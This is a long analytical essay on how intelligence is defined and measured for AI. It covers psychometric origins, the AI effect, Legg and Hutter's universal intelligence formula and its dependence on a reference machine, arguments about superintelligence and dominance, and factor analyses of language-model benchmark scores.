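Daston argues that once machines could calculate, calculation no longer counted as a sign of intelligence, so calculating machines did not lead naturally to AI. People first had to see intelligence itself as a form of calculation, as the founders of AI did in the 1950s. Two of the most prominent founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, helped write a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic, and chess soon became another standard test.

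Logic and chess were practical subjects for a new science because their rules are explicit and a proof or a checkmate settles whether the program succeeded. Educated people also find both difficult, so it seemed that a machine that could do them must be able to think. In 1958 Simon and Newell wrote that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". A quarter of a century later, The New York Review of Books cited the line as an example of the field's boasting. Early programs of this kind could solve puzzles and play games but were largely useless in the messier real world, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

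Researchers mistakenly applied to machines an inference that works fairly well for people. Someone who is good at logic has usually also learned to talk, recognise faces and cross a road, so nobody thinks to test for those things, but a theorem-proving program has learned none of them.

Logic was one of several possible starting points for AI research. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed a test based on conversation, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some researchers preferred to start with perception. Choosing logic also affected how researchers thought about human workers. *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration*, an essay on AI's effect on ideas of human ability, observes that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s variously expected computers to be "mentors", "colleagues", "assistants" or "slaves". Those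 who expected colleagues were assuming that efficient reasoning alone is enough to make someone a colleague.

Newell and Simon later defined intelligence in a way that covered far more than logic and chess. In 1976, they measured a system's intelligence by "its ability to achieve stated ends" despite the variations, difficulties and complexities of its surroundings (quoted in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*). This brought something close to a single quantity into AI without any help from psychology, because by this definition a system that reaches more goals in more conditions has more intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later turned this idea into a formula. The definition covers many kinds of task, but someone else has to state the ends. It does not measure the ability to decide which ends are worth pursuing, which Smith would have called judgement.

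### The AI effect

Once machines became very good at chess, people stopped regarding it as a sign of intelligence. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said that it had relied on brute force and understood nothing. The same happens with other tasks once a machine can do them, a pattern known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" of the field, since successful methods become ordinary engineering and AI researchers are left with only the problems they have failed to solve. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, and phones now do both.

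According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks that people redefine real intelligence to keep humans distinct. The magazine's more recent examples include GPT-4's score in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, and the result received little news coverage.

However, some of this is ordinary learning from evidence. People had thought that only a machine with broad intelligence could beat the world champion at chess. Deep Blue beat him and could do nothing else, so the assumption was wrong, and it made sense to stop using chess as a test. Binet's cashiers had already given people a similar reason to stop using mental arithmetic. It would be less reasonable to insist that a new test requires real intelligence, then decide after a machine passes that the test never required it. Researchers can avoid this by saying beforehand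 what a pass would show.

Companies now have money at stake in whether AGI has been reached. Under a revised agreement of October 2025, Microsoft keeps the right to be first to use OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, and a panel of experts must verify any such claim. In a commentary in Nature, summarised in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards, if comparisons are fair and not biased in favour of humans.

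*How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* claims that people are redefining intelligence as whatever AI can do, which is almost the reverse of the AI effect. It gives two examples of other concepts being narrowed in a similar way. Researchers who build game-playing programs treat play as making permitted moves in order to win, which leaves out most of the reasons people play cards with friends. Researchers in AI ethics turn fairness into a mathematical constraint on predictions.

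A philosopher who wants to know what is special about people has a reason to stop counting solved tasks as signs of intelligence, while a company with a new model to sell has a reason to keep counting them. The essay's examples are good evidence that researchers narrow a word's meaning in order to work with it, but weaker evidence that everyone else has adopted the narrow meaning. Most people who have read about Deep Blue, for example, still know that there is more to chess than winning.

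### How much does AI owe to psychometrics?

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher of science at the University of Venice, believes that AI got its idea of intelligence directly from mental testing. In *The Automation of General Intelligence* (2023), he argues that the field grew out of automating the measurement of workers' skills and behaviour, rather than from an attempt to explain intelligence. His main evidence is the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. The perceptron was designed to recognise patterns such as letters of the alphabet, and Pasquinelli contrasts it with programs based on logic.

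In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

Suppose three light sensors have weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. A pattern that lights only the first two sensors scores 0.3, so the answer is "no". If the right answer was "yes", training raises the weights of the two active sensors by, say, 0.2 each. The same pattern now scores 0.7, so the answer is "yes". After many such corrections, the weights may separate one kind of pattern from another.

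A person's score on the first principal component is also a weighted sum, in this case of test results, so the perceptron does resemble psychometric methods. Pasquinelli emphasizes this resemblance in *AI as a Measure of Human Intelligence*. He says that the perceptron imitated the brain only superficially, and that mathematically it automated techniques for analysing many variables at once, which Rosenblatt had learned from psychometrics. Rosenblatt certainly knew such techniques. His 1956 doctoral thesis at Cornell was on a new technique for multivariate analysis, according to a list of his works compiled by Nagy (2011).

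But the two sums get their weights in different ways. The principal component's weights are calculated from the correlations between tests, without any right answers to train on. The perceptron's weights are adjusted to correct its mistakes, not to capture what its inputs have in common, so it has no counterpart of g. Pasquinelli's description of neural networks as the automation of Spearman's "general intelligence" factor therefore goes further than the mathematics supports.

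Rosenblatt's stated aims also concerned how brains work in general, rather than how individuals differ in intelligence. Rosenblatt (1958) begins *The Perceptron* by asking how a biological system senses information, how it stores it and how the stored information affects recognition and behaviour. Dobson (2024) traces a different influence on him, through research on animals and the psychologist Eleanor Gibson, who was also at Cornell. Rosenblatt could well have taken his statistics from one part of psychology and his problem from another.

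In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) finds that AI researchers have debated general intelligence in machines "largely without reference" to the literature on testing people. One would expect them to refer to it if they had inherited their idea of intelligence from psychometrics. Krakauer doesn't mean this as a criticism, but it surprises him because psychologists already had a definition. They call intelligence general if scores on different abilities rise and fall together, whereas in AI "general" usually refers to how many things a system can do.

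Those are different properties. If one program did a thousand tasks well and its rivals were each good at a different few, that program would be general in the AI sense even if scores across all the programs were uncorrelated. The history of the term "artificial general intelligence" fits this distinction. According to Scientific American, the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, and it caught on because it moved attention from imitating people in conversation to competence across many domains.

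Krakauer mentions exceptions. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based their 2025 definition of AGI on a model of human abilities derived partly from John Carroll's hierarchy, and others have looked for a g factor in language models' scores. But these borrowings are recent and deliberate, and AI researchers would probably not have needed them if their field had relied on psychometrics since the 1950s.

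There is a stronger case that AI research took the form of its tests from intelligence testing. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, explain that schools turned the work of Spearman and Binet into written answers to questions set in advance. They argue that this preference for written proof of intelligence, especially strong in English-speaking countries, has deeply affected how people view and pursue AI. Pasquinelli draws on the historian Simon Schaffer's related point that an ordinary exam already resembles a Turing test, because the examiner knows nothing about the candidates and sees only what they have written. Such an exam is easy to give to a language model, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has done so with the test it uses to compare fifteen-year-olds around the world.

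The written exam makes it easy to apply the narrow conception of intelligence, whatever anyone believes about g. It also leaves out most of what an examiner might want to know about a machine. A school can assume that a pupil who writes a good answer about friendship has had friends, but an examiner can't assume this about a machine.

### Weizenbaum and Crane on a single scale

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the idea of a single scale from inside the field. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he criticised IQ for encouraging people to think of intelligence as a quantity on a straight line, and thought it equally misguided to ask how far along it a machine might get. In his view, intelligence means nothing until someone specifies a domain of thought and action. Reviewers from AI research complained about the book's style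 and found its position hard to pin down. One thought its accusations were shrill and distracted readers from more valuable points, but these complaints were not about his objection to the scale.

The philosopher Tim Crane makes a more general argument in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026). He says that many AI theorists hope to find out what intelligence is in general and then build it into a computer, which assumes that intelligence has a hidden nature that science can uncover. Crane thinks it has no such nature, because "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". Whether someone is thinking intelligently, rather than just thinking, is a judgement that depends on the context. People who are poor at mathematics may have a sharp insight into how others feel, and we call that intelligence too.

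On Crane's account, AI makers hold a narrow conception of intelligence because they mistake a definition for a discovery. People decide to use the word for performance on a restricted range of tests, such as IQ tests. This is harmless as a stipulation, but it does damage when they forget that they chose the definition and suppose that the tests have revealed what intelligence is. Crane concludes that no single scale could rank people, animals and machines, and that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

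The explanation is persuasive for anyone who searches for the essence of intelligence, but many AI developers do not. Newell and Simon's 1976 definition reads as a stipulation, and an engineer who wants a program that writes better code does not need a theory of intelligence. Crane also reaches his conclusion about superintelligence too quickly. "Healthy" is an evaluative word too, yet a doctor can say that one patient is healthier than another in nearly every respect. Bostrom's definition similarly compares performance across many domains, and it does not require intelligence to have a hidden nature. Crane himself accepts that there are real questions about what human cognitive capacities are.

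### Does a eugenic origin discredit the idea?

The most serious charge is that the idea of a single, measurable intelligence comes from eugenics, the movement to improve the population by controlling who has children. The philosopher Stephen Cave, the linguist Emily Bender, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) have all made versions of this charge. Watters, in *Intelligence Testing Regimes and Theatrics*, presents AI benchmarks as the latest in a line that runs from skull measurement through the American army's tests of First World War recruits to today's multiple-choice exams. She writes that intelligence testing always came with programmes to regulate immigration, marriage and reproduction, and that anyone who invokes "intelligence" joins that legacy. According to the forum post *Eugenics Powers IQ and AI* (2024), the psychologist Natasha Stovall argued in 2021 that AI takes from IQ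 the claim that human intelligence is "universal, hierarchical, measurable".

These critics are largely right about the history. Pasquinelli quotes Lewis Terman, the American psychologist who popularised the IQ test, assigning people to social classes by score in 1919. Terman wrote that those at 75 or below generally belonged to unskilled labour, and those between 75 and 85 mainly to semi-skilled work. Gould documented much of this history in *The Mismeasure of Man*.

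Still, a bad origin doesn't make a present claim false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the idea of correlation, which the harshest critics of g use to make their case. Defenders of testing reply that the scores have predictive power whatever the tests' inventors believed. If a test score helps predict who will fall ill, it would do so equally well if an egalitarian had written the test. Watters's description of the g factor as "utterly discredited" is true at most of g as a single cause, not of g as an index.

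AI researchers can also reply that benchmarks rank programs rather than people. Nobody infers from a model's score that some group of people should have fewer children, and Newell and Simon's definition contains no claim about heredity. Hendrycks and colleagues could borrow a list of human abilities from psychologists without adopting Terman's views on social class. Watters also suspects that the designers of AI tests don't bother to consult psychometricians. If so, it is less plausible that they inherited their ideas directly from psychometrics.

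Origins matter in some cases. If someone defends a test by saying its designers were impartial, the designers' motives are relevant. History is also a good reason to check whether a practice still does what it was first used for. Terman sorted people into jobs by score, and an employer who lets software sort applicants is doing something similar, so it is worth checking whether the software repeats his prejudices. But the check has to examine the software itself, because its origins don't determine whether it is unfair.

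Pasquinelli thinks such a check would not address the problem. He says that even a model that treated every identity fairly would still separate skilled from unskilled workers and rank one group above the other. This may be a good objection to ranking people by ability, but it applies equally to a driving test and does not depend on any link to eugenics.

The criticism is more convincing when it concerns the status of work. *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* reports that women and minorities were encouraged to learn to code in the 1960s and 1970s, and that those skills then lost value while fields dominated by white men kept theirs. Daston found that calculation had followed the same pattern well before AI existed. In 1931 the superintendent of the Nautical Almanac saw no reason why women could not be assistants, but recommended keeping the two highest positions for men, especially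 since machines now did most of the calculating.

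## Can "smarter than humans" mean anything if intelligence has many dimensions?

"Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning only in some comparisons. If a machine matches people at every ability on an agreed list and beats them at a few, it is smarter on any sensible way of adding up the list. If it is better at some abilities and worse at others, the answer depends on how much each ability counts, and nobody has found a way to set those weights that doesn't depend on someone's preferences. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the most ambitious attempt, a formula that defines intelligence as success in reaching goals.

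### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. IQ doesn't work for this because it only ranks a person relative to other people. The memory and arithmetic questions in some intelligence tests don't work either, because any computer can answer them easily. Legg and Hutter collected experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

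An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so the best strategy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess. They think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

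An agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a program could describe.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, following the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. When a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated rule, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, fits the same four numbers and gives 58, which would be marked wrong.

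The formula gives narrow AI very low scores. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, a fairly complex environment, but fails almost everywhere else. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from our senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score higher. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes something.

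### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose that there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 4. Their weights are 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁴ = 0.0625. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so it scores

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.1 = 0.231

Agent B does the reverse and scores 0.081. Agent C is an all-rounder that earns 0.6 in both. The last column shows what happens if the complexities are the other way round:

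| Agent | Reward in first | Reward in second | Score with complexities 2 and 4 | Score with complexities 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.231 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

The agents are the same in both cases, but A is nearly three times as intelligent as B in one, and the ratio is reversed in the other. The all-rounder comes first in neither case, though it would if the two environments had equal weights. A one-bit difference between them is enough to put one of the specialists ahead.

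Complexities can change in this way because a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language where the rules of chess are a built-in command but a maze has to be described square by square, chess is simple and the maze is complex. A language with a command for mazes and none for chess could reverse this. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language.

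For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Any of these machines can imitate any other using a translator program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most the translator's length. An extra hundred bits make little difference to a billion-bit description. In the formula, however, complexity is an exponent, so a hundred-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Two-bit translators, one in each direction, would be enough to swap the complexities in the table.

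Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could depend on the choice of reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how large the effect can be. It describes an environment in which one first move leads to the maximum reward forever and the other leads to no reward forever. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Every agent that happens to make the right first move then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of their other abilities.

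Leike and Hutter use a similar method to show that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest score on its own reference machine, can score close to the lowest possible on another. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. But nobody has found a good test of which machines are natural, so ruling them out to keep the formula is difficult. Requiring that the machine be easy to imitate on some standard machine raises the same problem, because someone must still choose the standard. That requirement also wouldn't exclude much, since ten extra bits are enough to reduce the weight of every ordinary environment about a thousandfold.

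Legg and Hutter defined many scales, one for each reference machine. Their most convincing rankings compare an agent with an extended version of itself. For example, they compare an agent that remembers only its last move with one that remembers its last two. These rankings are convincing because the extended agent can do nearly everything the simpler one can and more, so the weights have little effect on the result.

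### Chollet's definition

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how skilled it already is. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* quotes his definition, "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", which takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones.

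Two programs might learn an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after twenty hands and the other after a million. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, provided that its designers didn't give it more knowledge of cards to begin with. Skill counts for little under this definition if it comes from vast amounts of practice or from answers that engineers built in. Being superhuman at calculation would not in itself make a machine intelligent.

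Legg and Hutter appear to disagree with Chollet because they object to including efficiency in a definition of intelligence, but their objection is about computing resources, while Chollet is mainly concerned with experience. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. Their own formula also favours agents that learn quickly from little data.

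Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet mainly about scope. They wanted a scale for every possible agent, while Chollet thinks researchers should compare AI with human intelligence, over the sorts of tasks that people can learn. ARC-AGI, the set of puzzles he designed for this purpose, relies on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as the idea that objects persist. His approach avoids the arbitrary choice of a reference machine, but it applies only to tasks like those people can learn. Researchers would also still have to weight the tasks, since one system may learn languages quickly and mazes slowly, while another does the reverse.

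### Kelly's squirrel

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks it is a mistake to look for a scale. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, although people imagine it as a single quantity like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses higher up and superintelligent machines beyond them. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Calculators and search engines are also better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

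Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the ladder of evolution, which biologists have abandoned. Every living species has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so in his view cockroaches are as highly evolved as people. This is a fair point about ancestry, but species with equally long ancestries can still be compared in other ways, such as by height.

Kelly's argument about trade-offs is better. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He notes that after two centuries of industrial machinery, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

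He may be right, but the prediction undermines his claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. To predict that no entity will do everything better than us, Kelly must understand what that would mean, and most people would call such an entity smarter. The argument from trade-offs also compares a generalist with specialists that have the same resources. A modern phone does thousands of things and is still better at arithmetic than a 1970s pocket calculator. To be smarter than humans, a machine would have to beat humans at each task, but it wouldn't have to beat the best specialised machine.

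In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, psychologist Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, says that general intelligence doesn't exist in people or machines, because different abilities can be in tension. Young children learn fast and flexibly, but minds that change so quickly are poor at long-term planning. She expects similar limits in machines, and more resources might not remove them. If she is right, no single mind can be both the best possible learner and the best possible planner. However, a machine would only have to learn and plan better than humans do, and engineers could give it one part that learns quickly and another that plans.

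### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Susan Schneider disputes the expectation that AI will develop from narrow AI to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain and extend her view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine that behaves just like a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. A savant system exceeds this standard in at least one ability and falls short of it in others. She groups savant systems and superintelligences under the term "hyperintelligence".

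Her examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, which are much less specialised than a chess program. They surpass people in some ways but have struggled with tasks as basic as counting. Their weaknesses change from one version to the next, but her more lasting point is that engineers would have to "dumb down" a savant system's strengths to produce strict AGI, and they have little reason to do so. AI could therefore become very powerful without ever seeming like a person, and anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning sign may wait too long.

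This would be true even if intelligence were a single quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the summit passes the three-quarters mark, though they may take different paths. They then reject part of their own comparison, denying that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

Their reason is that an overall score requires a list of task types, a weight for each, a way of scoring them and a way of combining the scores. If one plausible model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible model will give it something very different. They don't work through an example, but a machine that is superhuman only in memory, calculation and speed of decision provides one. Suppose that there are ten abilities, and a typical person scores 1 on each. The machine scores 1,000 on those three and 0.01 on the other seven.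 Its average score is

(3 × 1,000 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 ≈ 300

so it seems to be three hundred times as intelligent as a person. But someone who thinks that serious incompetence should drag down the total might multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root instead:

(1,000³ × 0.01⁷)^(1/10) ≈ 0.32

Now the machine is about a third as intelligent as a person. Legg and Hutter's formula would give yet another result, because it caps an agent's total reward in any environment at 1. Being a thousand times better than necessary at one thing therefore adds nothing to the score.

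In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers suggested a partial remedy, using two measures instead of one. They graded performance in six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and separately classified systems as narrow or general. A chess program can then be superhuman and narrow without ranking above or below a chatbot that is mediocre at many things. But Scientific American points out that they didn't specify which tasks to use, or how many tasks make a system general. Those choices affect how a system is rated, just as the choice of weights affects a combined score.

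Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rather describe AI as "strange intelligence", a term that doesn't rank it above or below human intelligence. An intelligence is familiar or strange depending on how closely it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. An octopus is stranger than a dog, and AI is the strangest intelligence people have yet met.

When a machine's abilities differ greatly from ours, a strange mistake may not show that it lacks intelligence. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program never understood its categories, but experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggested that these programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical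 illusions, which fool people but don't show that we lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't by itself show that a machine has general intelligence.

Their advice on testing is sound, but their case against any overall score is weaker. They rely partly on Howard Gardner's view that human abilities are poorly correlated, which the evidence from IQ tests contradicts. They also accept that a single score loses much information only if the correlations are weak, so whether it would do so for machines depends on data about how strongly AI abilities correlate.

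Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't rule out every comparison either. They say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". If almost every plausible measure gives the same ranking of two systems, it doesn't matter much that the choice of measure is arbitrary.

### Are people general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, argues that humans are specialists who can't see their own limits, even though most talk of AGI treats them as the example of general intelligence. Evolution made us good at what our survival required, such as walking, seeing and planning, but we can't echolocate like bats. Our evolved skills feel easy to us but are hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever,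 is good only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him.

The Carlsen example shows that machines are better than people at chess, but not that people are specialised, since "good at chess" always means good compared with someone. One might draw the opposite conclusion, because evolution did nothing to prepare people for chess and Carlsen learned it anyway, which a bat could not do.

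Goldfeder and his colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, a 1997 result about methods of learning and optimisation. Suppose that a program has seen the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and must predict the next one. If every continuation is equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so no rule can beat a coin toss. More generally, no method is better than any other on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. They infer that general intelligence in the fullest sense is impossible, and therefore call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible.

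But Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, in which 0, 0, 0 is more likely to continue with 0, and the theorem doesn't apply to an unequally weighted average. Goldfeder and colleagues add that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This assumes that each task needs its own share, but a good learning method can serve many tasks. The formula also gives a score to whatever an agent achieves, without requiring success at every task.

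LeCun had made similar claims before the paper appeared. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis claimed only that brains are general, meaning that with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable.

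Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Hassabis is right that general and universal intelligence are different, but his definition of "general" is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program, including one that learns, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues set the standard too high. Most possible problems have no pattern to find, so every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of them, and by that standard a person is no more general than a thermostat. A more sensible test is how many problems a system can learn to solve, counting only those that people care about. By that test, people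 are more general than any other animal, though far from universal.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a target with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that we can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. But speed of learning differs between tasks just as skill does, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Their definition still avoids the problem of choosing weights, because a system that can learn to beat us at every human task ranks above us whatever the weights are.

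### Comparing minds without a scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also accept that greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater power. But they argue that people far outmatch chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

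This is a good answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible because intelligence has many dimensions. Kelly's squirrel has a better memory for acorns than we do, but people would clearly beat squirrels in a struggle over a forest. Some abilities matter much more than others there, and some can substitute for those we lack, as when a person who can't remember where a thousand acorns are draws a map.

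The comparison with chimpanzees has limits. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that human intelligence put us on the moon, but that took the work of many thousands of people and knowledge built up over centuries. It shows more about the difference between human societies and groups of chimpanzees than about the difference between individual minds. The comparison also establishes only that a wide gap is possible, and gives no reason to think that a particular machine has the abilities that would create one.

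Some comparisons don't depend on which abilities matter most. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. If the first system's scores are x₁, x₂ and so on, and the second's are y₁, y₂ and so on, the difference between their weighted totals is

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + …

When the first system dominates, none of the brackets is negative and at least one is positive, so the total is positive for any positive weights. In the earlier example, an agent that earned 0.95 and 0.2 in the two environments would beat agent A, which earned 0.9 and 0.1, whichever environment was simpler. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give the same order. Dominance also doesn't require a common unit for different abilities, because it only compares memory with memory and language with language.

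Dominance often gives no answer, because neither system is ahead on every dimension. Suppose either system is equally likely to be ahead on each dimension, independently of the other dimensions. With two dimensions, one system dominates the other half the time. With ten, the chance is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500. The chance is much higher if a system that is good at one thing is usually good at others too.

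Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another if every computable environment counts. If two agents ever behave differently in a way that affects their rewards, one can find a point where they choose different actions and construct an environment that from then on rewards only the apparently weaker agent's choice. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a more practical example. AIXI is, in theory, the best possible agent on Legg and Hutter's measure, but software built for driving would be better at driving a car because it starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads. It would do worse than AIXI almost everywhere else.

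Anyone who says that one system dominates another must therefore list the abilities being compared. Choosing those abilities is still a judgment, but a smaller one than choosing weights, because people who disagree about whether planning matters more than language can usually agree that both belong on the list.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to dominance, since it requires an intellect to greatly exceed us in virtually all domains of interest. "Of interest" limits which abilities are compared. "Virtually" allows exceptions, which strict dominance does not, but a few small exceptions rarely matter. Suppose that people score 0.5 on each of a hundred abilities, and a machine scores 0.9 on ninety-nine of them and 0.4 on the last. People have the higher weighted average only if the last ability carries more than 80 per cent of the total weight. Someone might give moral judgement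 that much weight, but few would give it to folding laundry.

Superintelligence is therefore a coherent idea even without the single scale that Crane rejected. Whether anyone will build one is a separate matter.

### Superior, or only more powerful?

The two arguments about narrow superhuman machines conflict on this question. If it's a mistake to add abilities up into one quantity, a machine that is superhuman only in memory, calculation and speed of decision is neither superior nor inferior to people overall. It is superhuman at calculation and subhuman at other things, and "superhuman" without a named ability applies only to a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

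This removes less of the danger than Kelly implies when he calls superhuman AI a myth. A machine can be more powerful than people without being smarter overall, because each contest depends on some abilities more than others. If a stock exchange fills orders first come, first served, a program that decides in a thousandth of a second will beat a wiser but slower trader, even if the program knows nothing else. But pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades without gaining any power, because no struggle for control depends on who multiplies fastest.

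The lack of a single scale weakens one reason for giving machines authority. If a machine were more intelligent than us on such a scale, someone could argue that we should defer to it in general, as a child defers to an adult. Without one, we need evidence of each ability before we trust a machine to use it. A bank could rely on a machine to calculate loan repayments, but would still need separate evidence that it can judge whether to lend the money.

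## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

AI systems' abilities mostly do rise together on the tests that researchers give them. A language model that does well on a history exam usually does well on law, medicine and programming too, and these correlations are stronger than the ones psychologists find among people. They arise partly because newer and larger models are better than older and smaller ones at nearly everything. Nobody has yet shown whether a single ability explains the rest of the correlation.

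### Models as test takers

Researchers borrow their method from psychology, with models in place of people and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in place of mental tests. They make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, correlate the columns, and look for a common factor or a first principal component, as Spearman's successors did with people.

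The result describes how models differ from one another, not how good they are. Suppose three models score 90, 94 and 98 on recalling facts, and 5, 7 and 9 on planning a journey. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variance, yet every model is excellent at recall and very poor at planning. A strong common factor is therefore compatible with uneven AI performance (jaggedness) and with what Schneider calls savant systems.

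### What the studies found

The most careful of the early studies is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), whose final version uses scores from March 2024. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed those that looked too similar, which left 591. The correlations between scores on the twelve tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, also more than is usual in people.

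Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities below the general factor, like the broad abilities in Carroll's hierarchy. They found only one, which combined reading with factual knowledge. The test most closely tied to the general factor was a set of questions on algebra and statistics, with a loading of 0.96. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the training and design a model needs for mathematics may also help it with other tasks.

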